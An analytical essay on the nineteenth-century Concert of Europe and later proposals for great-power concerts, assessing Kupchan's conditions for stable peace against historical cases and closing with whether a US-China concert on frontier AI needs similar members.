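Revolutions in Spain, Naples and Portugal in 1820 forced the great powers to decide whether to intervene. Klemens von Metternich, Austria's foreign minister, wanted joint backing to put down the revolution in Naples. The three absolute monarchies, Austria, Prussia and Russia, met that October at Troppau, in Austrian Silesia, while Britain and France sent only observers. In a protocol, the monarchies declared that any state whose government was changed by a revolution that threatened other states would cease to belong to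 the European alliance, and they bound themselves to bring it back, by force if necessary.

Viscount Castlereagh, the British foreign secretary, refused to accept this as a general rule. He thought a power could act against a revolution that directly threatened it, but only as an exception justified by the circumstances. He also answered to Parliament, which would hardly have approved a standing promise to help foreign monarchs suppress constitutions. In March 1821 an Austrian army restored the king of Naples to full power, and Britain did nothing to stop it.

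The two sides never resolved this disagreement. When France invaded Spain in 1823 to restore another king's powers, Britain objected but stayed out. By then Castlereagh was dead, and his successor, George Canning, was much more sceptical of the Concert. After 1822 the leading statesmen mostly stopped meeting in person and sent ambassadors instead. Lascurettes thinks the powers in effect accepted that they disagreed about revolutions and went on managing crises together. He points out that some of the Concert's greatest successes came later.

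The great powers exercised this restraint partly at the expense of people like the Neapolitans. It worked partly because they had tacitly divided the continent into spheres of influence. Members usually deferred to Austria in northern Italy, for example, and to Russia in parts of eastern Europe. If a revolution broke out in one member's sphere, the others could disapprove without having to act.

### Belgium, 1830–1832

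Belgium was harder, because it bordered France and lay in a region that Britain considered vital to its security. The victors of 1815 had joined it to the Netherlands as a barrier against France. When the Belgians rebelled, they challenged both a king and a border that the Concert was supposed to protect.

- **August to October 1830.** A riot in Brussels grew into a revolution, and the Belgians declared independence. The Dutch king, William I, asked the other powers for help, and Tsar Nicholas I wanted to send troops. France warned Prussia that if Prussian soldiers entered Belgium, French soldiers would too.
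- **November 1830 to January 1831.** Ambassadors of the five powers met in London and arranged a ceasefire. A revolt in Poland then tied down the Russian army. In December the ambassadors accepted that Belgium would separate. In January they declared that it would be permanently neutral, and the five powers promised to seek no territory or special advantage there.
- **February to June 1831.** The Belgian congress offered the crown to a son of the French king, Louis-Philippe. Lord Palmerston, now British foreign secretary, made clear that Britain would go to war over this, and Louis-Philippe declined. The Belgians then chose Leopold of Saxe-Coburg, a German prince with close ties to the British royal family.
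- **August to September 1831.** The Dutch army invaded and routed the Belgians. A French army came to Belgium's aid, and the Dutch withdrew. Palmerston threatened war unless the French left as well, and by the end of September they had gone.
- **October 1831 to May 1832.** The ambassadors drew up new terms, which were kinder to the Dutch. Belgium accepted them, and the three absolute monarchies ratified them after months of delay. William still refused.
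- **October to December 1832.** Britain and France decided to force him. Their navies blockaded the Dutch coast, and a French army besieged the citadel of Antwerp, which Dutch troops still held. The three monarchies would not take part, but they did not intervene. When the citadel fell, the French handed it to the Belgians and went home.

William finally accepted the settlement in 1839.

France gave up the Belgian crown for its royal family and twice withdrew an army from Belgium. French leaders may have acted out of fear rather than self-restraint, because Britain had threatened war over the crown and over the army's presence in 1831. Nicholas also seems to deserve little credit for restraint in the first year, because he needed his troops in Poland.

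The siege of Antwerp is better evidence, because Russia had crushed the Polish revolt by then and had soldiers to spare. Austria, Prussia and Russia still let a French army fight a legitimate king on behalf of rebels, only 17 years after Waterloo. They probably tolerated this because they had helped write the terms France was enforcing, and because those terms gave Belgium a king and kept France from annexing it.

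### How the Concert scores on each condition

Kupchan (2010) describes the Concert differently in two chapters. The table compares the theoretical chapter, *From International Anarchy to International Society*, with the later chapter on the Concert, which Seva Gunitsky quotes in the reviews by Taliaferro and colleagues.

| Condition | Theoretical chapter | Case chapter, in Gunitsky's quotations |
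|---|---|---|
| Institutionalized restraint | Missing in Austria, Prussia and Russia | "Considerable diversity as to regime type" |
| Compatible social orders | Present, because aristocrats dominated all five countries | "Diverse social orders" |
| Cultural commonality | The Concert benefited from narratives of cultural and religious commonality | "Not a high degree of cultural commonality" |

Kupchan calls **institutionalized restraint** helpful but unnecessary, and the Concert broadly fits that view. Austria, Prussia and Russia had no national parliaments to check their rulers, yet they accepted Belgian independence. Domestic checks could also either encourage restraint or discourage it. Parliament gave Castlereagh a reason to stay out of a general pact against revolution, but in 1831 many French deputies and newspapers wanted a bolder policy on Belgium than their king did. The case shows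 that great powers can hold back abroad without liberal institutions at home, but it doesn't show whether such institutions make restraint more likely.

Gunitsky's quotations are damaging to Kupchan's claim that **compatible social orders** are necessary. If the social orders really were incompatible, one of his own successful cases is a counterexample. Kupchan's short reply, that Gunitsky had discussed only three of the twenty cases, does not explain the quoted passages.

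A partial explanation is that diverse social orders can still be compatible. Aristocrats governed both commercial Britain and Russia, where most peasants were serfs. But if that one similarity is enough to make their social orders compatible, the condition is as easy to fit to the outcome here as it was in the Sino-Soviet case.

Kupchan also says that the members made up for their different regimes by agreeing not to interfere in one another's domestic affairs. Events in France support him. In July 1830 a revolution in Paris overthrew the dynasty that the victors had restored. The principles agreed at Troppau implied that the eastern monarchies should consider an invasion. Instead, all the other members recognised the new king, Louis-Philippe, within months, even though Nicholas despised him. Austria had sent an army into Naples over a smaller offence. France was probably spared because it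 was a great power and could fight back. Non-interference among the members may therefore have owed as much to deterrence as to any agreement among aristocrats.

**Cultural commonality** is the hardest to score because Kupchan's theoretical chapter is inconsistent about it. He writes that successful security communities tend to be culturally homogeneous and cites the Concert in support. Six pages later, he uses the Concert as an example of a group with greater diversity in culture, language and regime type.

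The historical evidence is mixed too. In the Holy Alliance of 1815, an Orthodox tsar, a Catholic emperor and a Protestant king pledged to treat one another as Christian brothers. They did not invite the Muslim Ottoman sultan to join. Castlereagh called the document "sublime mysticism and nonsense". The same Christian dynasties, whose courts mostly spoke French, had fought one another throughout the eighteenth century. Their shared culture therefore cannot explain why they began to cooperate in 1815, though it may still have been necessary for the Concert, since a necessary condition can be present for a long time without producing cooperation.

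Religious ties sometimes worked against the Concert. When the Greeks rebelled against Ottoman rule in 1821, Tsar Alexander I was under pressure to help fellow Orthodox Christians, particularly after the Ottomans hanged the patriarch of Constantinople. He did not go to war, because Castlereagh and Metternich persuaded him that helping rebels would endanger the peace and encourage revolution.

The members' shared identity was more political than cultural. According to *Ideas of Europe in Modern History (ca. 1800–1900)*, the settlement tied peace among states to monarchical order within them. The rulers also saw their states as great powers with joint responsibilities, the identity Cronin associates with concerts. Neither the monarchical nor the great-power identity comes mainly from ethnicity, race or religion, so neither is what Kupchan means by cultural commonality.

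Kupchan partly concedes that the Concert was never a full stable peace. If it was not, it could have lacked his two necessary conditions without refuting him. But then he could not also use it, as he does, to show that stable peace does not require democracy.

Gunitsky also objects that Britain and Russia held back after 1815 out of geopolitical need, since neither could risk provoking the rest of Europe. This objection is weaker because Kupchan can accept it: he thinks peace usually starts with strategic necessity rather than goodwill. Gunitsky is more convincing when he says that holding back is not the same as making a concession. Kupchan's sequence begins with one rival giving up something valuable to another, but the Concert began with a coalition that had just won a war.

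### Other explanations of the restraint

Jervis starts from that war. He thinks its costs and dangers made the victors more willing to cooperate. The powers also believed that wars and revolutions caused each other. A government that humiliated a neighbouring monarch might bring down the neighbour's regime and then face unrest at home. As late as 1854, the king of Prussia wrote that he would defend Austria against revolution out of "self-preservation". Britain and France worried less about this, but they too feared the most radical movements.

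This is the best evidence for something like compatible social orders, but it differs from Kupchan's mechanism, in which dominant groups profit from closer contact. Jervis describes rulers who restrained themselves because they were all vulnerable to the same disaster. Leaders of countries with very different social orders could restrain themselves for the same reason, provided they feared the same thing and believed that fighting would bring it about.

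Slantchev (2005), in *Territory and Commitment*, doubts that memories of the war had so much effect. He points out that the victors nearly fought one another in January 1815, before the peace was complete, and that other terrible wars, such as the First World War, did not make states as reluctant to use force. The second point shows only that a costly war is not enough to create a concert. Jervis claimed that such a war was necessary, and Slantchev agrees.

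Slantchev's own explanation is that the territorial settlement of 1815 was self-enforcing, meaning that no state could do better by breaking it, given how it expected the others to respond. This requires credible threats, made by states that have an interest in carrying them out and are strong enough to hurt the offender.

In his view, the Congress of Vienna met these requirements because each power got territory roughly in proportion to its military strength. Britain and Russia, the two strongest, got most of what they wanted and had little reason to change the settlement. France and Prussia might have wanted more, but any large gain would have harmed enough other states to unite them against it. Restraint was therefore in everyone's interest and did not require statesmen to be more high-minded than those of the eighteenth century.

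It is easy to call a state satisfied simply because it behaved well, which would make the argument circular. Slantchev tries to avoid this by asking whether Britain and Russia met their aims at Vienna, before the good behaviour started. He also says what would count against him:

- Britain or Russia tries to revise the settlement.
- France or Prussia revises it and nobody objects.
- Leaders show no concern about how a territorial change would affect other states' incentives.

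He expects dissatisfied states to test the others' resolve from time to time and to retreat when they meet resistance.

France behaved in much this way over Belgium. It considered putting a French prince on the throne, and later kept troops in the country for several weeks, but both times it gave way when Britain threatened war. The other powers could accept an independent Belgium because it was neutral and did not make France stronger. This can be explained without any similarity between Britain and France, so the case counts against both of Kupchan's necessary conditions, at least as conditions for a concert.

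Slantchev's theory does not prove the conditions irrelevant, because he deliberately leaves most of the social and cultural context out of his analysis. His theory also gives the conferences only a small role. *Securing Europe after Napoleon* (2019) describes the Vienna order as a "balance of negotiation" that rested on active cooperation rather than mutual military deterrence. The Belgian case suggests that both accounts are partly right. Palmerston's threats set the limits, but the five governments needed dozens of meetings to find terms they could all sign.

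The historian Paul Schroeder goes much further and argues that the Napoleonic Wars taught European statesmen new norms, such as respect for law and for one another's rights. If he is right, the Concert supports the idea that shared identity matters, although that identity would have come from experience rather than common ancestry or religion. Slantchev sees little hard evidence that the statesmen adopted such norms. He notes that Britain joined Austria in protecting France from harsh treatment in 1815 only when an understanding between Russia and France became a real possibility. Personal ties among Castlereagh, Metternich and Alexander probably helped in the early years, but the powers settled the Belgian crisis after two of the three had died.

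Korina Kagan is the most sceptical. She studied the years 1821 to 1841 of the Eastern Question, the long dispute over what should happen to the declining Ottoman Empire, and denied that the Concert restrained any of the powers there. According to Lindley's *Avoiding Tragedy in Power Politics*, she found a great deal of ordinary power politics and concluded that scholars who believe in international institutions had lost their best example in security affairs.

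She has some strong evidence. Russia went to war with the Ottomans in 1828 without the Concert's approval. In 1833 it sent troops to protect the sultan and signed a treaty with him that alarmed Britain and France. In 1840 Britain and the three absolute monarchies reached an agreement about Egypt without telling France, which caused a war scare.

Lascurettes instead counts Russia's behaviour in this period among the Concert's successes, because Russia repeatedly passed up chances to exploit Ottoman weakness. After defeating the Ottomans in 1829, for example, it took limited territory and did not break up the empire. But this restraint came from a calculation about rivals rather than loyalty to the Concert. A committee of Russian officials had advised Nicholas that a weak Ottoman neighbour was better than a partition in which the other powers would take shares.

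Kagan is therefore persuasive about the region she studied, but less so about the Concert as a whole. The Vienna settlement did not cover the Ottoman lands, as Alexander protested in 1821, and the powers disagreed about whether its rules applied there. The Concert's record within Europe is much better. No European state disappeared between 1815 and 1859, according to Lascurettes, although several had in the preceding decades.

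The Eastern crises also show that similar governments did not always side with one another. In 1840 Britain joined the three absolute monarchies against France, although Britain and France were both constitutional monarchies. In January 1815 Britain and France had joined absolutist Austria against Russia and Prussia. The western and eastern powers did divide over revolutions, but they often ignored that division when territory was at stake.

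Lindley takes a position between Kagan and the Concert's admirers. He asks whether meeting as a group gave the powers better information about one another's intentions and capabilities, and whether this helped keep the peace. Before the Concert, great powers dealt with crises in pairs. Five states need ten meetings for each to talk to every other, and a government's position may change before the last one. At a conference, all five can hear the same statement on the same day.

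To test whether this made a difference, Lindley compared the first five crises after Napoleon's defeat with the 1772 partition of Poland, when no such forum existed. He considered whether information might help by calming unjustified fears, preventing overconfidence or making bargaining easier. He also allowed that it could have the opposite effects, since a government that learns more about a rival may find its fears justified.

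He found a modest increase in information in four of the five crises. Two of these ended peacefully and two in peaceful standoffs. But the information helped mostly by making threats clearer and did little to remove misunderstandings. At Vienna, Russia wanted most of Poland and Prussia wanted Saxony. Britain, Austria and France made a secret alliance to stop them and revealed it the next day, and Russia and Prussia backed down. Such a quick exchange would have been impossible if governments had been writing to one another from their capitals.

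With one comparison case and five crises, Lindley cannot measure the effect very precisely. His results still suggest that rivals can benefit from regular meetings even if they have little in common and remain willing to threaten one another. The only norm he detects is the habit of meeting in a crisis. These findings count against the view that a concert depends on shared culture and against the hope that meetings alone will make governments more generous. Part of the advantage comes from replacing several bilateral meetings with one, so a concert of two states would not have it.

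### Why the Concert broke down

Kupchan argues that the Concert broke down because its members' social orders diverged. Britain and France developed commerce and industry faster than the eastern monarchies, and their governments did more to accommodate the growing middle class. Britain, for example, gave more middle-class men the vote in 1832, while Austria relied on censorship and police. On his account, the revolutions of 1848 exposed this gap and effectively ended the Concert. He uses the case to support a broader claim that when a zone of peace breaks down, social and cultural tensions usually come before geopolitical rivalry.

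It is doubtful that the Concert ended in 1848. *Concert of Europe* concludes that the Vienna system survived the revolutions, and the powers' behaviour afterwards supports this. In 1849 Russia sent an army to help Austria defeat the Hungarians and took no territory in return. In 1852 all five powers signed an agreement on the succession to the Danish throne, which had become entangled with a dispute over German-speaking lands. Even in the summer of 1853, after Russian troops had entered Ottoman territory, diplomats from the other four powers met in Vienna and drafted a compromise. Nicholas accepted it, but the Ottomans demanded changes, and the effort failed. Governments that had abandoned the Concert in 1848 are unlikely to have made these efforts. The better end date is the Crimean War, which began in October 1853 and which Britain and France joined the following March.

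If widening social differences had caused the war, the more liberal societies should have lined up against the more conservative ones. Britain and France did fight Russia, which fits. The rest does not fit so well:

- France had become less liberal. Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte, the nephew of Napoleon, overthrew the republic in 1851 and made himself emperor the next year.
- Austria turned against Russia, its fellow absolute monarchy, only five years after Russia had rescued it. It pressed the Russians to withdraw and signed an alliance with Britain and France, though it did not fight.
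- Prussia stayed neutral.
- Aristocrats still dominated British foreign policy. Most members of the cabinet that took Britain into the war were peers or the sons of peers.

The last point is the hardest for Kupchan to explain. He argues that the Concert held together because aristocrats dominated its member states, but aristocrats still largely made the decisions when it fell apart.

The revolutions of 1848 mattered mainly because they changed who was in charge. They drove Metternich from office and opened the way for Louis-Napoleon, who won the French presidency that December, largely on his uncle's name. He wanted to overturn the settlement of 1815, which Louis-Philippe had mostly accepted. This fits Kupchan's warning that moves towards democracy can encourage nationalism better than it fits his argument about social orders.

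Jervis explains the decay more simply. Memories of a great war fade, and each government comes to remember its own sacrifices for unity better than those of its partners. A soldier who had been 20 at Waterloo was 58 when the Crimean War began. Fading memories probably made leaders more willing to take risks, but they explain a gradual weakening better than the outbreak of a particular war in a particular place.

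Slantchev's argument can explain why the powers went to war over the Ottoman Empire. The negotiators at Vienna had dealt only with European lands, so no bargain like the one that restrained the powers in Belgium covered the Ottoman Empire, where British and Russian interests collided. The crisis there gave France a chance to turn Russia against the Vienna settlement, although Russia had been one of the two powers most satisfied with it. After its defeat in 1856, Russia had far less reason to defend the borders set in 1815, and it stood aside while France and Prussia helped to redraw them in the wars that united Italy and Germany.

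Slantchev doubts that the Concert could have contained Prussia for much longer anyway. The negotiators had given Prussia land on the Rhine that seemed of limited value at the time, but it was rich in coal and within fifty years was supporting Prussia's industrialisation. New technology had made Prussia's share worth far more than anyone had expected, without any change in the borders.

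## The Kupchan brothers' 1991 case for a new European concert

The end of the Cold War renewed interest in the Concert of Europe. Humphreys lists John Mueller, Richard Rosecrance and Philip Zelikow among the scholars who wanted to build something like it. Charles and Clifford Kupchan published their proposal, "Concerts, Collective Security, and the Future of Europe", in the summer of 1991. At the time, the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's alliance with Eastern Europe, was breaking up, and NATO, the Western alliance, had lost its main enemy.

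### From collective security to a concert

The brothers placed collective security and concerts on a single range. At one end is ideal collective security, where every state belongs to the system and has a legal duty to help resist aggression anywhere. At the other end is a concert of a few major powers. In their view, the core of every arrangement on this range is that members organise in advance to resist any member that turns aggressor.

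Turanova (2010), in *Russian Proposals for a New European Security Treaty*, lists three advantages that the brothers saw in collective security over ordinary balancing:

- It deters better. Under a balance of power, states that feel safe tend to stay out of a war, so an aggressor can hope to face a coalition no stronger than itself. If everyone has promised to help the victim, it should expect a much stronger one.
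- The institutions encourage states to cooperate.
- Cooperation in turn eases the security dilemma, because states that broadly accept the same order have less reason to fear one another's armies.

A hypothetical example shows how much the promise could matter. Suppose a large state is thinking of attacking a small one, and stopping it would take at least three of the four other major powers, each of which decides independently whether to help. If all four have promised to help and each is 90% likely to keep its promise, the chance that at least three will help is about 95%. If they have promised nothing and each is 50% likely to help, the chance drops to about 31%.

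The members of a concert make no such promise, so the brothers' argument that collective security deters better than balancing doesn't fully apply to a concert. Regular meetings might still make help somewhat more likely, and the other two advantages could still hold.

The Kupchans chose a concert anyway because they thought ideal collective security could drag states into wars that did not concern them and turn small conflicts into large ones.

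In Turanova's summary, they also named three preconditions for collective security. First, no state can be stronger than all the others combined, since it would then have no reason to fear them. Second, the major powers must have similar ideas of what a stable and acceptable international order looks like, so that none of them wants to overturn it. Third, they must form a minimal political community, in which each sees the stability of the whole group as in its own long-term interest and accepts some sacrifices for it.

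### Five powers inside a larger body

The brothers wanted to build their concert inside the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE). The CSCE began as a series of Cold War negotiations that led 35 states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, to sign the Helsinki Final Act in 1975. In November 1990 its members declared the Cold War over and gave it its first permanent offices, including a conflict prevention centre in Vienna. But the CSCE worked by consensus, as the Canadian official Anstis (1992) explained in *CSCE mark II*. It was poorly suited to a crisis because any one of its several dozen member governments could block a decision.

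The brothers proposed a small security group of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Germany. The group would watch for emerging disputes, consult privately and coordinate a response. The full membership would continue work that required every member, such as exchanging military information and verifying arms cuts. The brothers hoped the small group would make decisions possible and the larger body would make them legitimate. They also wanted to keep NATO until the new arrangement had proved itself.

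Poland, for example, would have had a voice in the full CSCE but no seat among the five. Poles had good reason to dislike this, because great powers had repeatedly decided Poland's fate without consulting them.

The 1991 preconditions differ a good deal from the three conditions in Kupchan's 2010 book:

| Precondition in 1991 | Nearest idea in 2010 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| No state is too strong for the others to stop | A restrained leading power, one of the triggers | In 1991 the others must be able to stop the strongest state; in 2010 it holds back by choice |
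| Major powers agree on an acceptable international order | Compatible social orders | The first concerns views on foreign policy, the second the interests of powerful groups at home |
| A minimum of political community | Shared identity, built partly on cultural commonality | The first needs a belief in common interests, but no common ethnicity or religion |

The three 1991 preconditions do not include institutionalized restraint. An autocracy could meet them all if it was satisfied with the existing order and not too powerful. The 1991 and 2010 lists are compatible because a concert is a more modest goal than the stable peace Kupchan tried to explain in 2010.

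### The dependence on Soviet reform

The brothers' optimism depended heavily on domestic change in the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev had allowed the communist governments of Eastern Europe to fall in 1989 and had accepted a united Germany inside NATO in 1990. In November 1990 he signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which required the Soviet Union to destroy or withdraw far more weapons than the West had to. These concessions involved sacrifices of the kind that Charles Kupchan later considered the best evidence of good intentions.

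They were also the policy of one leader, Gorbachev, whose hold on power was weak. In January 1991 Soviet troops killed 14 people in Vilnius while trying to stop Lithuania from leaving the Soviet Union. That August, hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev. The coup failed within days, but by the end of December the Soviet Union had dissolved and Russia had taken over its seat in the CSCE. Events overtook the brothers, as they did Gambles, who was working on *European Security Integration in the 1990s* that year when the August crisis changed the study's subject.

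The Soviet collapse affected at least two of the preconditions. It left the United States without an equal. The other powers together could still have resisted an American attack, especially with nuclear weapons, so the first precondition literally held. But they could no longer realistically stop the United States from using force against a smaller country.

The collapse also made it harder to agree on an acceptable order. Borders inside the Soviet Union became international ones, and about 25 million ethnic Russians were left outside Russia. Boris Yeltsin's government accepted those borders and in 1994 promised in writing to respect Ukraine's. When the article appeared, nobody had needed to ask whether later Russian governments would keep such a promise.

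### The objections of Betts and Mearsheimer

Betts (1992), in *Systems for Peace or Causes of War*, argued that collective security could make Europe more dangerous. States would turn local wars into general ones if they took their obligations seriously, and if they did not, governments that had relied on the system would discover too late that no one would help them. According to Rendall (2002), in *Concerts and Collective Security*, critics commonly feared that such complacency might stop states from balancing against an aggressor in time.

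Betts made a related point about arms control. The CFE treaty set equal limits for two blocs, such as 20,000 tanks each, but one of the blocs dissolved within months. Once nobody knows who will be on which side, equal limits no longer guarantee a balance. Three countries with 100 tanks each are evenly matched one on one, but if two of them combine, the third is outnumbered two to one.

In "The Promise of Collective Security" (1995), the brothers replied that a failed collective security system should leave its members no worse off than they would have been without one. The states directly threatened would still have every reason to ally, as under a balance of power. This argument is convincing only if those states have kept their armies and plans in good order. The brothers' 1991 advice to retain NATO largely met this objection, but it also gave governments less reason to invest in the new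 body.

Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, made a more basic objection to the theory of collective security. It requires states to trust one another, he argued, but does not explain how they could come to do so when they can never be certain of one another's intentions. By planning for how to deal with aggressors, members admit that some of them may turn out to be aggressors.

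Mearsheimer also listed nine requirements that he thought states would struggle to meet. Several apply only to the ideal form of collective security, since members of a concert don't have to treat all aggression as wrong, surrender their right to decide on war or turn every local conflict into an international one. Others still apply to a concert, because states are reluctant to act against old friends, distrust old enemies and try to leave the fighting to others, and because large coalitions take a long time to assemble. The United States needed more than six months to put together the coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991.

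He was harsher about the brothers' idea that concerts and collective security belong on a single range. He argued that a concert follows the balance of power, which collective security rejects, so a concert cannot be a milder form of collective security. He complained that the brothers described the strengths and flaws of collective security and then recommended something else. Concerts, he said, usually form after the defeat of a would-be dominant power, last a few years and break down when the members' interests conflict. He thought even the nineteenth-century Concert had worked well only until 1823.

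The brothers answered that he had defined collective security so narrowly that only its least practical form qualified. They argued that concerts are also a form of collective security because their members agree to resist aggression together under common rules. They also denied that states need complete trust at the start. In their view, some states want only security, their behaviour and domestic politics give others evidence of this, and institutions can help that confidence grow.

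Ruggie (1995), replying to Mearsheimer, pointed to the United Nations as a collective security body founded on a concert of great powers. The UN shows that governments can combine collective security and a concert in one institution. It gives less reason to expect the combination to work well, because each great power could veto action and the Security Council was deadlocked for much of the Cold War.

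The Kupchans were more persuasive than Mearsheimer about trust. Gorbachev's concessions should have changed a reasonable observer's estimate of Soviet intentions. Mearsheimer is right that no state can be certain of another's intentions, but governments routinely make decisions under uncertainty. He was also right that the brothers' strongest arguments supported a system they were not proposing. He further denied that such institutions change how states behave, and events in Europe soon provided some evidence on that question.

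### The Contact Group in Bosnia and Kosovo

War broke out in Bosnia in 1992 after the country left Yugoslavia. In April 1994 the United States, Russia, Britain, France and Germany formed the Contact Group to negotiate an end to the war. These were the same five powers as in the brothers' design, with Russia in place of the Soviet Union, but they met outside the CSCE and dealt with only one region.

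The five began with conflicting sympathies. Germany had pushed for early recognition of Croatia, Russia was closest to the Serbs, and many in Washington wanted to arm the Bosnian government. Even so, by July 1994 they had agreed on a map that gave 51% of Bosnia to a federation of Bosniaks (Bosnian Muslims) and Croats, and 49% to the Serbs. The Bosnian Serb leaders, whose forces held about 70% of the country, rejected it.

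The five could not agree to impose the map, and the war continued. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces murdered about 8,000 Bosniak men and boys at Srebrenica. NATO began a bombing campaign at the end of August over Russian objections, while Croatian and Bosnian government troops advanced on the ground. The peace agreement at Dayton, Ohio, that November kept the 51–49 division. Russian soldiers then served in the peacekeeping force under an American general.

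The Contact Group helped by producing the territorial formula and reducing the risk that outside powers would back opposing sides, as they had in the Balkans before 1914. But Russia was too weak in 1995 to fight for the Serbs, so the danger of a wider war was probably small anyway. The case therefore gives moderate support to the brothers' claims about bargaining and little to their claims about enforcement.

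In 1999 the Contact Group, which Italy had joined, tried to settle the conflict between Serbs and Albanians in Kosovo, a province of Serbia. Russia would not accept a NATO force there against Serbia's will. NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days without the approval of the UN Security Council, where Russia had a veto. The Soviet collapse had exposed this weakness, that the strongest member and its allies could go ahead without the rest when the members disagreed. Consultation did not end, since Russia later helped persuade the Yugoslav president to accept terms, but the bombing had already shown Moscow that NATO would act without its consent.

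### NATO's enlargement and Russia's place

The most important decision about European security in the 1990s was whether NATO should admit the former members of the Warsaw Pact. Rotfeld's *Europe* records that the alternatives under discussion in 1993 included keeping these countries out and recognising them as a zone of special interest to Russia. Their governments wanted to join, understandably, given Russia's history in the region.

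Mearsheimer predicted that NATO would probably not expand much to the east because Russia strongly opposed it. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined in 1999, and seven more countries, including the three Baltic states, followed in 2004. Russia's opposition mattered less than he expected because Russia had no good way to act on it. Charles Kupchan also opposed enlargement at the time because he thought it would divide Europe again.

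NATO tried to compensate Russia with new forums. The Permanent Joint Council of 1997 let Russia consult with the alliance, but the members usually agreed on a common position before meeting with Russia. Its replacement, the NATO–Russia Council of 2002, was closer to a concert because Russia took part as an equal and decisions required consensus, but it covered only chosen subjects such as terrorism and arms control. NATO kept the right to decide everything else alone, including whom to admit. In 2008 it promised that Georgia and Ukraine would one day become members.

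Relations were already poor by then. Turanova describes how Russia suspended its participation in the CFE treaty in December 2007 and fought a war with Georgia the following August. In 2008 Russian president Dmitry Medvedev proposed a legally binding European security treaty based on equal and indivisible security. Western governments agreed to discuss it, mainly in the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE, formerly the CSCE), but no treaty resulted.

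In 2014 Russia annexed Crimea and supported an armed revolt in eastern Ukraine. NATO suspended practical cooperation with Russia. With Russia's agreement, the OSCE sent monitors, who recorded thousands of ceasefire violations but could not stop them. Averre describes how Russia and the West each came to deny the other's legitimacy. A concert cannot survive this, because its members have to accept one another as partners in managing the order. The NATO–Russia Council met in January 2022 to discuss the Russian troops around Ukraine. Six weeks later Russia launched a full-scale invasion, then used the OSCE's consensus rule to end the monitoring mission.

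### Missing conditions, a missing concert or a bad idea?

One explanation of this record is that Europe lacked the conditions for a concert. For instance, the Cold War ended without the great war that Jervis thought necessary. Lagon gives a different reason for scepticism in *The Illusions of Collective Security*. He applies to the 1990s Earl Ravenal's older rule that briefly united victors tend to mistake their unity for a lasting concern with world order.

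If missing conditions explain why nobody built a concert, they should have been missing in the early 1990s. The evidence is mixed. Washington's unmatched power was a problem from 1992, but Russia's leaders broadly accepted the new borders for most of the decade, even though Russian forces intervened in Moldova and Georgia. Russia had become openly hostile to the settlement by 2014, perhaps partly because it was excluded, but that later hostility cannot explain why nobody built a concert in 1993.

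According to a second explanation, nobody tried the idea, so it did not fail. *A call for a security order in Europe based on collective security* blames the West for failing to integrate Russia on an equal footing and for expanding NATO instead. In 1994 Russia proposed an executive committee of leading states to run the CSCE, an arrangement fairly close to the brothers' plan. Western governments turned it down, partly because it might have given Russia a say over NATO.

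This explanation is right that no group of five ever had general responsibility for European security. That does not show that such a group would have prevented the later wars, and its advocates need to explain why the United States would have agreed to it. A state that can get most of what it wants through its own alliance has little reason to give a weaker rival a veto, so the first precondition helps to explain why the concert was never built.

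The third explanation, Mearsheimer's, is that a concert works only while the powers' interests happen to agree. Kosovo supports him, since the powers had a suitable forum and still could not agree. The events of 2022 also support him, since a council designed for such crises met and achieved nothing. Bosnia counts slightly against him, because the five powers reached a common position from different starting points. But none of these bodies had the authority that the Kupchans wanted to give their security group, so their failures are weak evidence about a full concert.

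Ukraine would have been the hardest problem for any concert. The nineteenth-century powers settled the Belgian crisis by making Belgium neutral, and some advocates of a concert think neutrality could have worked for Ukraine too. But Ukraine had been legally committed to staying out of military alliances since 2010 when Russia seized Crimea. Advocates can reply that NATO's 2008 promise of membership still stood, and that protesters had just driven out a Ukrainian president friendly to Moscow. Even so, if Russia wanted control over Ukraine's domestic politics, neutrality would not have satisfied it, and the other powers could have kept the concert together only by giving Russia a sphere of influence that most Ukrainians did not want.

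The war also bears on Kupchan's later condition of cultural commonality. Russians and Ukrainians are both mostly East Slavic and Orthodox by tradition, and many Ukrainians speak Russian, so few neighbours are closer by his measures. In a 2021 essay, Vladimir Putin wrote that they were one people and used this to deny that Ukraine had a separate future. Kupchan never claimed that similarity guarantees peace, but his account of narratives deals mainly with stories of kinship that bring rivals together, whereas Putin used one to justify taking over a neighbour.

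## Whether a concert needs the conditions of stable peace

The argument against a concert over frontier AI is that the United States and China lack compatible social orders and cultural commonality, and that a concert cannot work without them. The second claim relies on Kupchan's 2010 book, but that book is about stable peace, and he has since proposed concerts among states that have very little in common.

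### Six members and no votes

In *The New Concert of Powers*, Haass and Kupchan (2021) choose the members of their proposed concert by power and influence, regardless of their form of government. The six members together account for roughly 70% of both world output and military spending. Each would send a senior permanent representative to a headquarters outside the member states, perhaps in Geneva or Singapore. The African Union, the Arab League, ASEAN and the Organization of American States would keep delegations there but join meetings only on matters that concern their regions.

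The members would talk in private and look for consensus, without formal votes, vetoes or binding agreements. They would pass their decisions to other bodies to carry out, such as the United Nations for peacekeeping. A member that objected could stay out instead of blocking the rest, as Britain did over Naples in 1821. Any member could also act alone when it thought its vital interests were at stake. The agenda would cover respect for existing borders and many shared problems, including how to set rules for artificial intelligence.

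The members would accept their differences over democracy and political rights, and could still criticise one another's governments. But Haass and Kupchan explicitly assume that no member is "a revisionist power bent on aggression and conquest". In March 2021 they judged that neither Russia nor China was yet such a state, although Russia had already taken land from Georgia and Ukraine.

Eleven months later, Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Under the proposal, the other members would have expelled and rallied against an aggressor that routinely threatened their interests. But China and India declined to condemn the invasion at the United Nations and bought more Russian oil, and a body that works by consensus could hardly have expelled Russia without them. This is a serious problem for the proposal, but it does not show that a concert needs similar members. Russia refused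 to accept existing borders, which a state could do whatever its social order or culture.

Haass and Kupchan also considered and rejected a "G-2", in which the United States and China would oversee world order together. They thought much of the world lay beyond the two countries' reach, and that the two might not cooperate reliably and would be tempted to divide the world into spheres of influence. These are good objections to joint oversight of the world, but they are weaker when applied to an agreement between the two countries to limit their own conduct.

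In *Bringing Order to Anarchy*, Kupchan proposes several concerts instead of one. He told Georgetown SFS that he expects each region to increasingly follow its own rules, while the concerts provide the oversight that the United Nations is too big and too often paralysed to supply. The concerts would again include autocracies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *New CFR Book by Charles A. Kupchan*.

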